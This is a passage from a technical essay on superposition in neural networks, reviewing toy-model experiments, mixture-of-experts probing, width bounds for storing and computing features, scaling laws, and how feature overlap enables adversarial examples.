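Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, had already found that the outcome of training can depend on how it starts. They used 512 features, each active on one input in 64, so a typical input had eight active features. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers. A layer of ReLU neurons processed these numbers, and a linear readout estimated the original 512 values from the layer's output.

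To measure how monosemantic a neuron was, they activated each feature alone and divided the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all the features. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if the ratio exceeded 0.999.

Networks with 1,024 neurons, two for every feature, reached the same loss at different learning rates (the size of the training steps), even though the rate affected how interpretable their neurons were. Many neurons were polysemantic at low rates, but at the highest rate 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that came close to the threshold.

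The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which keep small interference from activating them. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at around −1, so that no neuron fired at first, and let weight decay raise them until neurons began to respond. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. This method produced highly monosemantic layers at every learning rate they tried, with a similar loss. Penalising the activations, as Lecomte and colleagues did, produced comparable results at the best setting.

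They then varied the number of neurons. The loss fell until there were more neurons than features and then almost levelled off, while the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising. The effect of the negative starting bias on the loss also depended on width:

| Neurons for 512 features | Loss with a negative starting bias, compared with a starting bias near zero |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | about the same |
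| 256 to 512 | slightly higher |
| more than 512 | lower |

Jermyn and colleagues tentatively concluded that polysemanticity compensates for a network having too few neurons. The table partly supports this, since monosemantic layers had the advantage once there were enough neurons. But a wide layer that started with biases near zero could still end up largely polysemantic.

Even the most monosemantic layers kept some neurons that responded to many features. There was about one such neuron per input to the layer, with 33 for 32 inputs, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128. Together, these neurons compute a linear function that adjusts the network's confidence in its outputs, so they aren't leftovers from random initialization.

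Results from Jermyn and colleagues suggest that a wide layer can have polysemantic neurons because the layer before it is narrow. Their layer of neurons was wide, but it received only 64 numbers, and the features already overlapped in those numbers. When they made the features more common, monosemantic neurons became rarer. These neurons had almost disappeared by the time an average input had about 128 active features, twice the number of inputs to the layer.

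Results differed in the absolute-value version of the task. More monosemantic solutions had a lower loss, but a negative starting bias did not reliably lead to them unless the learning rate was high or the bias changed slowly. Training often settled on polysemantic solutions with a higher loss than others available at the same width.

### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Extra neurons usually add weights, so a wider network might improve simply because it has more weights. Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid the added computation by removing connections at random, but even moderate removal raised the loss considerably. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, had more success by training an ordinary network and then dividing its neurons.

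They replaced each neuron with two or four smaller ones and divided its inputs among them without overlap. Each smaller neuron kept a copy of the original's outgoing weights. They then removed the smallest weights until the network had as many non-zero parameters as before, and continued training.

In the simplest test, the network had to decide whether any of eight conditions was true. Each condition, which Kong and colleagues call a clause, required four particular inputs to be on, and no two clauses shared an input. The original network had eight neurons, and the researchers split each one in two.

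| Network | Neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 78.7% |
| Split at random | 16 | 88.7% |
| Split with each clause's inputs kept together | 16 | 99.4% |

They interpret this as evidence for superposition, because separating features that had shared neurons improved accuracy. Across their experiments with clauses, splitting also raised the features' capacity and, in all but one setting, lowered the similarity between neurons' weights. When the researchers varied the number of neurons, both changes accompanied higher accuracy.

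Some of this improvement in the measures follows from the method, though. Two parts of the same neuron share no inputs, so their incoming weights have zero similarity as soon as the neuron is split. The accuracy results are more informative.

They also don't show that the original network was short of neurons. One neuron can detect a clause by adding its four inputs to a negative bias, set so that the total is positive only when all four inputs are active. Eight neurons are therefore enough for eight clauses, and the original network could have solved the task without sharing neurons, but it had learned clear weights for only some of the clauses. Splitting seems to have helped here by letting training reach a better solution, rather than by relieving a shortage of neurons.

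Splitting generally helped more when there were fewer neurons or more clauses, as the superposition hypothesis would predict. With eight neurons, the gains levelled off beyond about 16 clauses.

Random splitting achieved a little under half of the gain in the table. It helps because it rarely leaves two clauses together. For that to happen, all eight of their inputs must land in the same part of a neuron, and the probability is about 1/2⁸ for each part. Since there are twice as many neurons after splitting, the expected number of such collisions falls by a factor of 2⁷, or 128. But random splitting can also break up a clause. If it divides the 32 inputs into equal halves, it keeps a clause's four inputs together only about 10% of the time. With eight original neurons, about 43% of clauses would then have no neuron that receives all four inputs, which may explain much of the remaining gap.

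On image classification, random splits did about as well as splits based on groups of related inputs, and both beat the original networks. Kong and colleagues suspect their grouping method did not find the real features. Splitting helped about as much as a modest increase in network size. For example, a network with 32 neurons split four ways matched an ordinary network with about 1.2 times as many weights.

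The number of neurons is only part of the explanation. Networks with the same numbers of neurons and non-zero weights as the split networks, but with overlapping inputs, generally did worse. Separating the inputs helped, whether or not the separation followed any known features.

### Running only part of the network

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that mixture-of-experts models might reduce the pressure to share neurons. These models divide a layer into blocks of neurons called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each input. In an ordinary, or dense, layer, a neuron reserved for a feature with p = 0.001 uses computation on every input but is useful on only one in a thousand. Sharing the neuron among several features makes it useful on more inputs. If the model can skip the neuron when its feature is absent, there is less reason to share it.

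Elhage and colleagues had only preliminary results to support this. When they compared how much different codes reduced the loss per neuron activation, superposition did not appear to be optimal.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested the idea in toy models with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions in total. The dense model used all 20 dimensions together. The others divided the dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts and activated between a fifth and a quarter of the experts on each input. Models with more experts represented fewer features per dimension. The dense model represented well over one feature per dimension, while the mixture-of-experts models tended to stay near one.

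This agrees with the prediction, but the dense model had a lower loss at every level of sparsity. The gap was about 0.03 to 0.08 and narrowed as the number of experts increased. With 100 features and 20 dimensions, a model that represents about one feature per dimension has to leave out most of the features. The experts reduced superposition largely by dropping features that the dense model kept. Chaudhari and colleagues also describe an ideal model that avoids superposition without dropping features, but it needs a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together, or 4,950 experts for 100 features with two active at a time.

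In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested 12 trained language models with the same kind of probe that Gurnee and colleagues used, limited to 1 to 64 neurons. They probed for 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX (a typesetting language), computer code and ordinary text. For each concept, they searched every layer, and every expert in the mixture-of-experts models, and kept the best result.

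A single neuron from an expert often detected a concept almost as well as a larger group did. Dense models did much worse with one neuron, but the gap narrowed as the probe used more neurons. The gap was larger for models that activated a smaller fraction of their experts. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts at a time, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

Mixture-of-experts models have more neurons in total than dense models that do the same amount of computation, so a search for the best neuron has more candidates. Herbst and colleagues controlled for this by comparing OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, a dense model of similar total size. The mixture-of-experts model still did better, although it used only about a seventh as many parameters per token. This is the best evidence that the routing itself makes a difference.

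The probes may still overstate how monosemantic the neurons are. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. Ignoring tokens that a neuron never processes is reasonable, but it also leaves out examples of the concept that went to other experts, so a neuron could score perfectly while missing many of them. A high score also doesn't rule out other meanings, as Gurnee and colleagues' neuron for paper titles showed.

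Chaudhari and colleagues measured overlap between feature directions in toy models, whereas Herbst and colleagues measured how well individual neurons detect concepts. Nobody has yet shown that experts reduce the number of features per dimension in a large language model.

### Neurons or directions

Defenders of the superposition hypothesis can reply that most of these results concern neurons, while the hypothesis concerns directions. Scherlis and colleagues noted in 2022 that overlapping feature directions are only one of several causes of polysemantic neurons. Another is rotation of the feature directions relative to the neurons. On this view, finding polysemantic neurons in a wide layer doesn't refute superposition.

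The reply is correct, but it weakens some of the original evidence for the hypothesis. Olah and colleagues proposed superposition partly to explain neurons like the one that responds to both cats and cars. If such neurons can appear in layers with room to spare, they are much weaker evidence that a network has run out of room.

The distinction is also harder to apply to incidental polysemanticity. Two features with opposite weights on one neuron meet both conditions in the definition by Prieto and colleagues, even when the layer has thousands of unused dimensions and a shortage of dimensions did not cause the overlap.

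Counting the recoverable features per dimension resolves this. Shi and colleagues also define a superposition benefit, which compares the layer's reconstruction with that of the best code of the same width whose directions are all perpendicular. If a layer has at least as many dimensions as features, a perpendicular code can reconstruct the features perfectly, so sharing can't improve on it.

| Source of the polysemantic neurons | Directions overlap | Recoverable features per dimension | Benefit over perpendicular directions |
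|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | no | at most 1 | none |
| Chance pairing in a wide layer | yes | at most 1 | none |
| Useful sharing in a narrow layer | yes | can exceed 1 | positive |

### Measurements that could separate the causes

Without a list of the features, researchers can't apply these measures to language models. Even deciding whether a neuron has several meanings can be difficult. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron may seem to respond to several concepts because they share a word. A neuron that fires for both river banks and savings banks may just detect the word "bank". To check, researchers can compare how the neuron responds to one word used in different senses with how it responds to different words with related meanings.

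If a neuron's meanings are unrelated, retraining the network at the same width would directly test whether the layer has too few neurons. Jermyn and colleagues in effect did this by changing the learning rate and the starting biases. If the retrained network represents the same features with single-meaning neurons and its loss is equal or lower, the layer had enough neurons. Failing to find such a solution would be less conclusive, because training might have missed it.

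Changing a layer's width while keeping the data and the rest of the network the same can also help tell the two explanations apart. Under the chance account, doubling the width of a layer that already has enough neurons should roughly halve the number of polysemantic ones. If scarcity is the only cause, polysemantic neurons should disappear once there is a neuron for every feature. Researchers could also save the network at the start of training and check whether two features that later share a neuron were both already more aligned with it than with any other neuron.

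*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes an experiment on a single neuron that could be used when a model is too expensive to retrain. Researchers would duplicate the neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that the network's output stayed the same, add a little noise to the incoming weights and continue training. The experiment was meant to remove incidental polysemanticity, but it could also help diagnose the cause. If the copies specialised in different features without lowering the loss, the features had probably shared the original neuron by chance and without harm. If the loss fell, the features had been interfering with each other, either because the layer had too few neurons or because training had settled on a poor arrangement. Researchers could distinguish between these two causes only by retraining the model at its original width.

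## How narrow a layer can be and still store or compute its features

A layer with plenty of neurons can still share them among features by accident. But below some width, no arrangement of directions lets later layers use every feature, so the network has to drop some features or make errors. The minimum width depends on what the network must do with the features. The results below assume that at most k of the n features are active at once.

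### Storage for a decoder that can search

Suppose we know every feature's direction and at most k features are active at once. We could then recover the feature values from a layer's activations by finding the list of values with the fewest active features that would produce those activations. This works as long as no two allowed inputs produce the same activations. Two such inputs differ in at most 2k features, so it is enough that in any set of 2k directions, none is a weighted sum of the others. Random directions have this property once the layer has 2k dimensions. In principle, a layer with 20 dimensions can store any 10 active features out of a million.

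This fails in practice because a tiny error in the activations can change the answer, and there are about 3 × 10⁵³ sets of ten features to check. Compressed sensing solves both problems with a somewhat wider layer. The decoder chooses the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which a computer can find efficiently. For example, if a layer of width 2 holds (1, 1), the features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) could both be active at strength 1, for a sum of 2. A feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) could instead be active alone at strength 1.41. The decoder chooses the single feature, which is correct if k = 1 but could be wrong if k = 2.

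Results from 2006, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, build on, show that this decoder recovers every allowed input exactly at a width of order

k log(n/k).

The proof uses directions that roughly preserve length, meaning that whenever only a few features are active, the activation vector is about as long as the vector of feature values. This keeps different sparse inputs from ending up close together. For any one set of k features out of n, random directions preserve length with high probability. To make this hold for every such set at once, the width has to scale with the logarithm of the number of sets, which is about k log(n/k). With a million features and k = 10, k ln(n/k) is about 115, and the required width is a constant multiple of that.

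### One fixed readout for every input

A neuron in the next layer computes one weighted sum, with the same weights for every input, so it can't search through lists of features. Garg and colleagues therefore separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means the activations are a sum of feature directions, and linear accessibility means a fixed weighted sum can recover each feature.

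They require every reading to be within ε of the true value, for every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. Their construction reads each feature along its own direction and keeps every overlap below ε/k, so the error stays below ε even if all the active features push a reading the same way.

Random directions can achieve this. The probability that two of them overlap by more than μ falls exponentially with mμ², so the earlier bound on nearly perpendicular directions, with a tolerance of ε/k, guarantees a suitable set at a width of about

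4k² ln n / ε².

For a million features, k = 10 and ε = 0.5, the width is about 22,000. Squaring the number of features, to a trillion, only doubles the width, while doubling k quadruples it.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no other design can do much better. The width must be at least of order (k²/log k) × log(n/k), provided ε is not too small for the number of features. Their proof uses a table of how strongly each readout responds to each feature. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank (the number of independent rows) can't exceed the layer's width. By a known theorem, such a table must have a high rank if all its other entries are small. So if the layer is too narrow, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.

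One bad pair isn't enough to break the readout. But if every large group contains a bad pair, there must be many bad pairs overall, and by a theorem about graphs, some readout responds too strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so an input that activates just those k features gives that readout an error of more than ε.

This argument allows the network to read a feature along a different direction from the one that represents it. This matters because two features can then have very similar directions without interfering. Garg and colleagues show this by adding one long vector to every feature direction and a second long vector to every readout. The feature directions become almost parallel, but the readings stay accurate because the two added vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the original feature directions and readouts.

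Adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout doesn't lower the bound either, even if the features are on-off and the readout only has to detect them. If the ReLU's output is positive exactly when the feature is present, the weighted sum before it must already be higher on every input with the feature than on any input without it, so a threshold on that sum would work equally well. The ReLU made sharing worthwhile in the toy models because they minimised average squared error, and it could remove small readings for hundreds of absent features that would otherwise add to that error. With a tolerance of 0.5, a reading of 0.3 for an absent feature already counts as correct, so there is no need to remove it.

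### Worst cases and typical cases

The bounds of order k log(n/k) and k² differ because they allow different decoders. The first applies to decoders that search for the active features and account for their interference, and the second to fixed weighted sums, which must be accurate despite the interference.

The k² also comes from requiring the readout to succeed on every input. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that for a fixed set of k active features, a linear readout succeeds with high probability at a width of order k log n. In the worst case, k overlaps all have the same sign and their sum grows in proportion to k, but typically positive and negative overlaps partly cancel and the sum grows only with √k.

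For on-off features with random directions, the interference in each reading is typically about √(k/m), by the earlier rule of thumb. The largest of n such errors is about √(2 ln n) times that, so the layer needs a width of about 8k ln n to keep them all below 0.5. The table compares the three requirements for a million features.

| Active features | Searching decoder, before the constant | Linear readout, typical input | Linear readout, every input |
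|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 110 | 220 |
| 10 | 115 | 1,100 | 22,000 |
| 100 | 920 | 11,000 | 2.2 million |

The last column gives the width at which the random construction is guaranteed to exist, though a narrower layer may also work. With 100 active features, the guarantee is useless because a layer of width one million could give every feature its own axis.

The typical case seems more relevant to trained networks. Training reduces the average loss, so it does little to prevent interference among ten features that never occur together in the data. But features in text are correlated, and if the features that interfere most with each other also tend to occur together, the bad cases won't be rare.

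### Reading new features from a stored code

So far the layer only has to reproduce its input. A network also needs to combine features, for example to detect that a text is both in French and about law. The logical AND of two on-off features is a simple case.

Computing the AND of every pair of features takes hardly more width than storing the features, if each AND has its own readout. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed this in *The Ball and the Box*, using random directions and a random set of k active features. Each readout adds the readings of its two features, so it gets about 2 if both are active, 1 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. The natural threshold is therefore 1.5. For a million features and k = 10, their formulas give a width of about 2,200 for all 500 billion ANDs to be correct with high probability.

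A higher threshold reduces this to about 1,400. Pairs with one active feature outnumber pairs with two by about 10 million to 45, so it makes sense to leave more room for error in the readings of pairs with one. If we instead require the expected number of errors to approach zero, the widths are about 2,600 and 1,500. This is stricter because an inactive feature with an unusually high reading can spoil its AND with all ten active features at once, so a few such cases can raise the average considerably. These formulas are exact only in the limit of very large layers.

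But Li and colleagues count only the width of the stored code. The network would still need 500 billion readout units. Using fewer neurons as well requires each neuron to help compute many ANDs.

### Sharing neurons among all the pairs

Hänni and colleagues showed how to do this in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. Each neuron watches a random subset of the inputs, with a weight of 1 for each and a bias of −1. It computes

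ReLU(number of active inputs it watches − 1),

so it fires only if at least two of them are active. To read the AND of two inputs, we average the neurons that watch both.

Suppose there are a million inputs and 20,000 neurons, and each neuron watches each input with a probability of 5%. Any two inputs then have about 50 neurons in common. With three inputs active, the average over those 50 neurons is typically:

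- about 1.05 if both inputs in the pair are active, because all 50 neurons fire and a few also watch the third active input;
- about 0.1 if one is active, because a neuron then fires only if it happens to watch one of the other two active inputs;
- about 0.01 if neither is active, because a neuron would have to watch at least two of the three active inputs.

A threshold of 0.5 easily separates these cases. By a rough estimate, all 500 billion answers are correct on more than 99% of such inputs. A layer with one neuron per pair would need 500 billion neurons.

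Hänni and colleagues prove something stronger, that every reading is within ε on every input with at most k active features. They have to rule out every unlucky coincidence, such as a pair whose shared neurons nearly all watch some third input. For a fixed k, their proof gives a width of order

log⁸ n / ε².

This grows extremely slowly as n increases, but it is enormous at realistic sizes. As Shi and colleagues calculate, log₂ of a million, raised to the eighth power, is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. Dividing by ε² for ε = 0.1 gives 2.5 × 10¹², five times as many neurons as one per pair would require. With natural logarithms, the eighth power would be only 1.3 × 10⁹. Either base is consistent with the theorem because the constant is left open. The theorem therefore describes how the width grows, but we can't use it to work out how wide a particular network should be. The estimate for 20,000 neurons suggests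 that the design works at much smaller widths if we accept occasional errors.

The construction also assumes that the layer receives each input separately. If the previous layer already holds the inputs in superposition, each neuron receives only approximate values, and the small errors from its many inputs add up. The required width then grows roughly as √n/ε², times logarithmic factors. For a million inputs, √n alone is 1,000.

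Errors can also build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues alternate the AND layers with layers that round each feature back towards 0 or 1. With these corrections, a network of width roughly n^(2/3) × k² can imitate a deep logical circuit with n values per layer. This holds for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep every layer of the circuit sparse. Shi and colleagues caution that the argument for this result is a proof sketch with draft material.

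### Networks that can compute any task in a family

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that compute selected pairwise ANDs rather than all of them. Each task is an ordered list of n′ pairs of inputs, and the network has to output the AND of each pair in that order. The architecture is the same for every task, and only the weights determine which one the network performs.

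Representing the n′ answers takes only about log n′ dimensions if few are active at once. Computing them takes more because the weights have to specify the task. If two tasks give different answers on some input, the same weights can't perform both without error. A family of F such tasks therefore needs at least F different settings of the weights, and distinguishing those settings takes at least log₂ F bits.

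With a million inputs there are about 5 × 10¹¹ possible pairs. Choosing an ordered list of a million of them takes about

1,000,000 × log₂(5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 39 million bits.

If each weight has 8 bits, the network needs about 4.9 million weights. A single square layer with that many weights has about 2,200 neurons. By contrast, 220 neurons are enough to store the answers so that a linear readout can recover whichever one is active.

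With a trillion outputs, the storage width only doubles, to about 440, while the minimum width for computing rises about a thousandfold. In general, this lower bound is of order √(n′ log n′) neurons, assuming a fixed number of square layers and a fixed number of bits per weight. It holds for any activation function and any pattern of connections between neurons.

Nearly half of the 39 million bits specify only the order of the outputs. If any order is acceptable, about 20 million bits remain, and the width in the example falls to about 1,600.

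The bound also holds when the network is allowed some errors. If it may be wrong on a fraction ε of the test inputs, one set of weights still can't perform two tasks acceptably when they differ on more than a fraction 2ε of those inputs. Adler and Shavit find a large enough collection of tasks that differ from each other by this much, and apply the counting argument to it. The tasks are like the messages in an error-correcting code, which remain distinguishable after some of their symbols change.

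### Why the bound does not cover a single function

The counting argument does not give a bound for a network built for one particular task. In Adler and Shavit's other family of tasks, each task rearranges n features into a given order. For a million features, an arbitrary order takes about 18 million bits to specify, but leaving the features where they are takes almost none. The bound therefore applies to an architecture that must handle any order, and to most individual orders, but not necessarily to an order with a simple pattern.

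Computing all the pairwise ANDs is another exception. It has about n²/2 outputs, but Hänni and colleagues' network with inputs in superposition has a width of only about √n, roughly the fourth root of the number of outputs. This is well below Adler and Shavit's bound for arbitrary lists of the same length, which doesn't apply here because this list can be described briefly as "every pair".

Whether the bound matters for a language model therefore depends on how regular its features are. A model that has to learn an arbitrary list of word combinations, such as which pairs of words form fixed expressions, has to store that list in its weights, but it may need far fewer weights if a general rule produces the combinations.

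Adler and Shavit also designed networks that come close to their bound, with about √n′ × log n′ neurons. For inputs that few outputs use, they give each output a random set of neurons, called an output channel. Both of the output's inputs feed into its channel, which is active only if both are on. Inputs that many outputs use would crowd these channels, so they get reusable codes instead, much as in Hänni and colleagues' design. Later layers remove the remaining noise with thresholds, so the answers are exact and one such network can feed into the next. The design allows only two active inputs at a time. Extending it to k multiplies the width by about k × 2ᵏ × log n, and k × 2ᵏ alone exceeds 10,000 when k = 10.

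### What weights could do and what training finds

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. A layer can drop some features even when it is wide enough to share its neurons among all of them, as happened in the compressed-ReLU networks trained on squared error.

Some evidence suggests that training can find similar designs. Adler and Shavit report that later work found output channels in small networks trained in the usual way on AND tasks. Heimersheim and Mendel (2023) found that small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, had little effect on its output, as we would expect if the network corrects errors. Hänni and colleagues call this only weak evidence, and other mechanisms could also make a network insensitive to small changes.

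They also proved that ANDs can be read from a layer without training it. In a layer of ReLU neurons with random, normally distributed weights and no biases, the AND of two inputs can be read by comparing the neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign with the neurons whose weights have opposite signs. If only one input is active, both groups have the same average activation, about 0.40 for weights with a standard deviation of 1. If both are active, the weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so the averages are about 0.80 and 0.33. The difference is therefore about 0.47 when the AND is true and zero when it is false.

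Other active inputs add noise and make this difference smaller, but averaging over more neurons reduces the error in proportion to 1/√m. For fixed k and ε, a width that grows only as a power of log n is enough to make every pairwise AND readable.

This could explain a puzzling result from Marks (2024), who found that probes on language models could detect the exclusive-or of arbitrary pairs of features, which is true when exactly one of the two is present. The exclusive-or of a and b equals a + b − 2(a AND b), so a linear probe can read it whenever the two features and their AND are linearly readable. The model may have no use for most of these combinations. Researchers who find an AND by probing a trained layer should therefore repeat the test on the untrained network, as Heap and colleagues did with sparse autoencoders.

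## What width does to loss and to adversarial errors

The bounds in the previous section concern designed networks. To find out how width affects trained networks, researchers vary it and measure the networks' behaviour. Shi and colleagues list two behaviours that superposition might explain: loss falls steadily as networks get larger, and tiny changes to an input, chosen by an attacker, can make a network give the wrong answer. Both may depend on whether a layer drops the features that don't fit or lets them overlap.

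### Loss from dropped features and loss from overlap

Researchers call the regular fall in loss as models grow a neural scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used the ReLU toy model to study how this law depends on width. Their features differ in frequency, inputs have one active feature on average, and an active feature is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2.

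Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control how much the features overlapped. Strong enough positive decay shrinks the directions of rarer features to zero, and the layer keeps roughly the m most common features. They call this weak superposition. Negative decay pulls every direction towards length 1, so the layer represents all the features and lets them overlap. They call this strong superposition. The same data and width can therefore lead to either outcome.

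In weak superposition, nearly all the loss comes from the dropped features. A dropped feature costs its average squared value whenever it is active, which is 4/3 here, so the loss is about

4/3 × the sum of pᵢ over the dropped features,

where pᵢ is the frequency of the i-th most common feature. The trained models followed this closely. How fast the loss falls with width then depends on how many rare features there are. If frequencies fall as 1/iᵃ, with a above 1 and a very long list of features, the loss falls as 1/m^(a−1). For a = 1.2, doubling the width removes only about 13% of the loss.

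In strong superposition, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the width, so doubling the width roughly halved it. Liu and colleagues tested 10,240 features at widths from 8 to 1,024, with feature frequencies that fell exponentially, as a power law or linearly. The fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. At a given width, models with more superposition had lower loss.

The 1/m is the average squared overlap between two random feature directions of length 1. On any m perpendicular axes, the squares of the second direction's coordinates add up to 1, so if it is equally likely to point anywhere, each square averages 1/m. When one axis lies along the first direction, the square of the coordinate on that axis is the squared overlap. Arranging the directions carefully can hardly lower the average squared overlap. By the earlier bound on total overlap, it is at least (n − m)/(m(n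 − 1)), which is 0.0099 for 10,240 features and a width of 100, compared with 0.01 for random directions.

This breaks down when a few features are far more common than the rest. A layer can hold only about m²/2 directions with equally small overlaps, and Liu and colleagues found that the trained models assigned these directions to the common features and crowded the rare ones together. When a was above about 1.5, the loss fell faster than 1/m, roughly as 1/m^(2(a−1)). They observed this rule in experiments and explained its two extremes, but did not derive where the transition between them occurs.

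### The test on language models

To compare the toy model with language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. The last layer of a language model has one direction per token and scores each token by projecting the activations onto that token's direction. They examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had a direction of nonzero length, and the average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as 1/m.

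They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

L = C/mᵇ + L₀.

C and b are the same for every model. L₀ is the loss that extra width cannot remove, for instance because many sentences have several reasonable continuations. It can differ between model families and collections. The fit gave b = 0.91 ± 0.04. The Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained for a 2022 study of scaling, gave a similar result. Their loss falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.35, and the number of parameters grows as width to the power 2.52. Combining these exponents gives b = 0.88 ± 0.06.

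If a layer kept only its most common features, as in weak superposition, its loss would fall much more slowly as it widened, because the frequency of the i-th most common token is roughly proportional to 1/i.

Still, I think the agreement on overlap is weak evidence. Randomly chosen directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so an untrained output layer should show the same agreement. A language model also has to score every token in its vocabulary, which makes it harder to drop a token than to drop a feature in the toy model. The measurements cover only the output layer, and the features a model learns for itself in its middle layers could behave differently.

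The exponent is more informative, but wider language models usually have more layers too, so width was not the only thing that varied. Liu and colleagues suggest that designers keep the losses due to width and depth roughly in balance, so that the total still falls as 1/m, but they don't know how loss depends on depth. They also cite a toy model in which loss falls as 1/m because many parameters perform the same task and their noise averages out. They think this explanation applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need.

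### The width at which every feature is worth keeping

Weight decay determined whether Liu and colleagues' layers dropped features. Guo and colleagues found that their narrow layers dropped some features even though all were equally common. They worked out how width affects whether a layer drops features.

A rough calculation leads to their formula. Suppose k of n features are active on average, with values between 0 and 2 as before. Interference adds an error to each reading, with an average square of 4k/(3m). To keep nearly all the absent features at zero, the ReLU needs a negative bias about √(2 ln(n/k)) times as large as the typical error. But the bias also lowers the readings of the active features. Lengthening the feature directions can remove three-quarters of the resulting squared error. It can't remove the rest, because the bias takes the same amount off weak and strong values while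 lengthening adds more to the strong ones. The squared error for each active feature is therefore about

1/4 × 2 ln(n/k) × 4k/(3m) = (2k/3m) × ln(n/k).

Dropping a feature adds 4/3 to the loss whenever that feature is active, at any width. Keeping every feature is worthwhile only if the loss from keeping them is lower, which requires a width on the order of k ln(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the number active at once. For Guo and colleagues' 10,000 features with 50 active, that is about 265, up to a constant factor. The minimum width in compressed sensing has the same form.

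Well below this point, most features have no direction, so the loss barely depends on width and is proportional to k. Well above it, the loss falls as 1/m and grows almost as the square of k. By the formula, going from 50 to 100 active features multiplies the loss by about 3.5. Liu and colleagues instead found that loss was proportional to the number of active features, possibly because their inputs had only about one to seven active at a time, whereas the formula assumes many.

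As a layer gets wider, it adds features from most to least common, and it needs more width to represent them all than if they were equally common.

It isn't clear which side of the transition a language model's middle layers are on. If 300 of 10 million features are active, a rough guess based on the sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, then k ln(n/k) is about 3,100. Llama 3 8B, an open language model, has a width of 4,096. The constant factor is unknown and the feature counts are little more than guesses, so such a model could be keeping all its features or dropping many of them.

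### Trading depth for width

A transformer's parameter count grows roughly with its depth times the square of its width, so doubling the width without adding parameters leaves only about a quarter of the layers. To find which shapes make the best use of a given number of parameters, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small language models in 152 shapes, at twelve sizes from 300,000 to 50 million parameters.

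To measure overlap across the whole network, they looked at how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. For every pair of inputs, they calculated the dot product between the output's response to one and its response to the other, averaged over examples. They then squared these numbers, added them up and took the square root. The result is large if the responses are strong, and larger still if different inputs push the output in similar directions. They call this overlap gradient superposition.

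At budgets of 10 million parameters or more, the shapes with lower loss also had smaller responses, with a correlation of at least 0.95 within each budget. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the correlations were −0.19 and −0.06. The best depth grew as the budget to the power 0.46. The approximate formula for the parameter count then implies that the best width grows as the budget to the power 0.27, so with ten times as many parameters, the best network would be about 2.9 times as deep and 1.9 times as wide.

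Sun and colleagues use linear regression to explain the link between loss and response. If the data barely constrain some direction, fitting the noise there can produce a very large coefficient. That coefficient worsens predictions and makes the output respond too strongly to the input.

This explanation doesn't require superposition, and the measure doesn't count features. Sun and colleagues also applied the measure to the toy experiment in which a layer of width 2 memorises a small dataset. On their largest dataset, always outputting the average training example gave a loss of 0.9924, slightly better than the trained network's 0.9932. The constant output has a response of zero, so a small response can mean that a model ignores its input. Still, the experiment shows that the widest model for a given budget isn't necessarily the best.

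### How overlap helps an attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network makes a mistake, although a person would still give the same answer. Overlapping features can allow such small changes to have large effects.

In the storage model, changing each feature j by a small amount δⱼ shifts the reading of feature i by

the sum over every feature j of (wᵢ · wⱼ)δⱼ.

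Suppose the attacker can make a change of total size ε, meaning that the squares of all the δⱼ add up to ε². The attacker shifts the reading of feature i the most by changing each feature in proportion to its overlap with feature i. If the directions have length 1, the shift is ε/√Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is the capacity of feature i. For a feature with its own dimension, the shift is ε, and the attacker has to change the feature itself. For 1,000 evenly arranged directions in 100 dimensions, the capacity is 1/10 and the shift is about 3.2ε, most of which comes from tiny changes to hundreds of other features.

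Sparsity doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can activate many features at once and choose their signs so that the interference adds up. A negative bias also gives little protection to a feature that is already active.

Elhage and colleagues calculated this attack for every feature in their toy models and used the most damaging one. As the features became sparser and the layer represented more of them, vulnerability rose more than threefold, closely following the number of features per dimension.

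In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the test with 100 features, a width of 20 and a more standard attack, which follows the slope of the loss. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't know why the dip occurs, but conclude that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

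In both experiments, the researchers varied the amount of superposition by changing how sparse the features were, which also changed the inputs under attack. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, hide the effect, because sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs and so give an attack fewer paths through the network.

### Attacks on classifiers with a narrow layer

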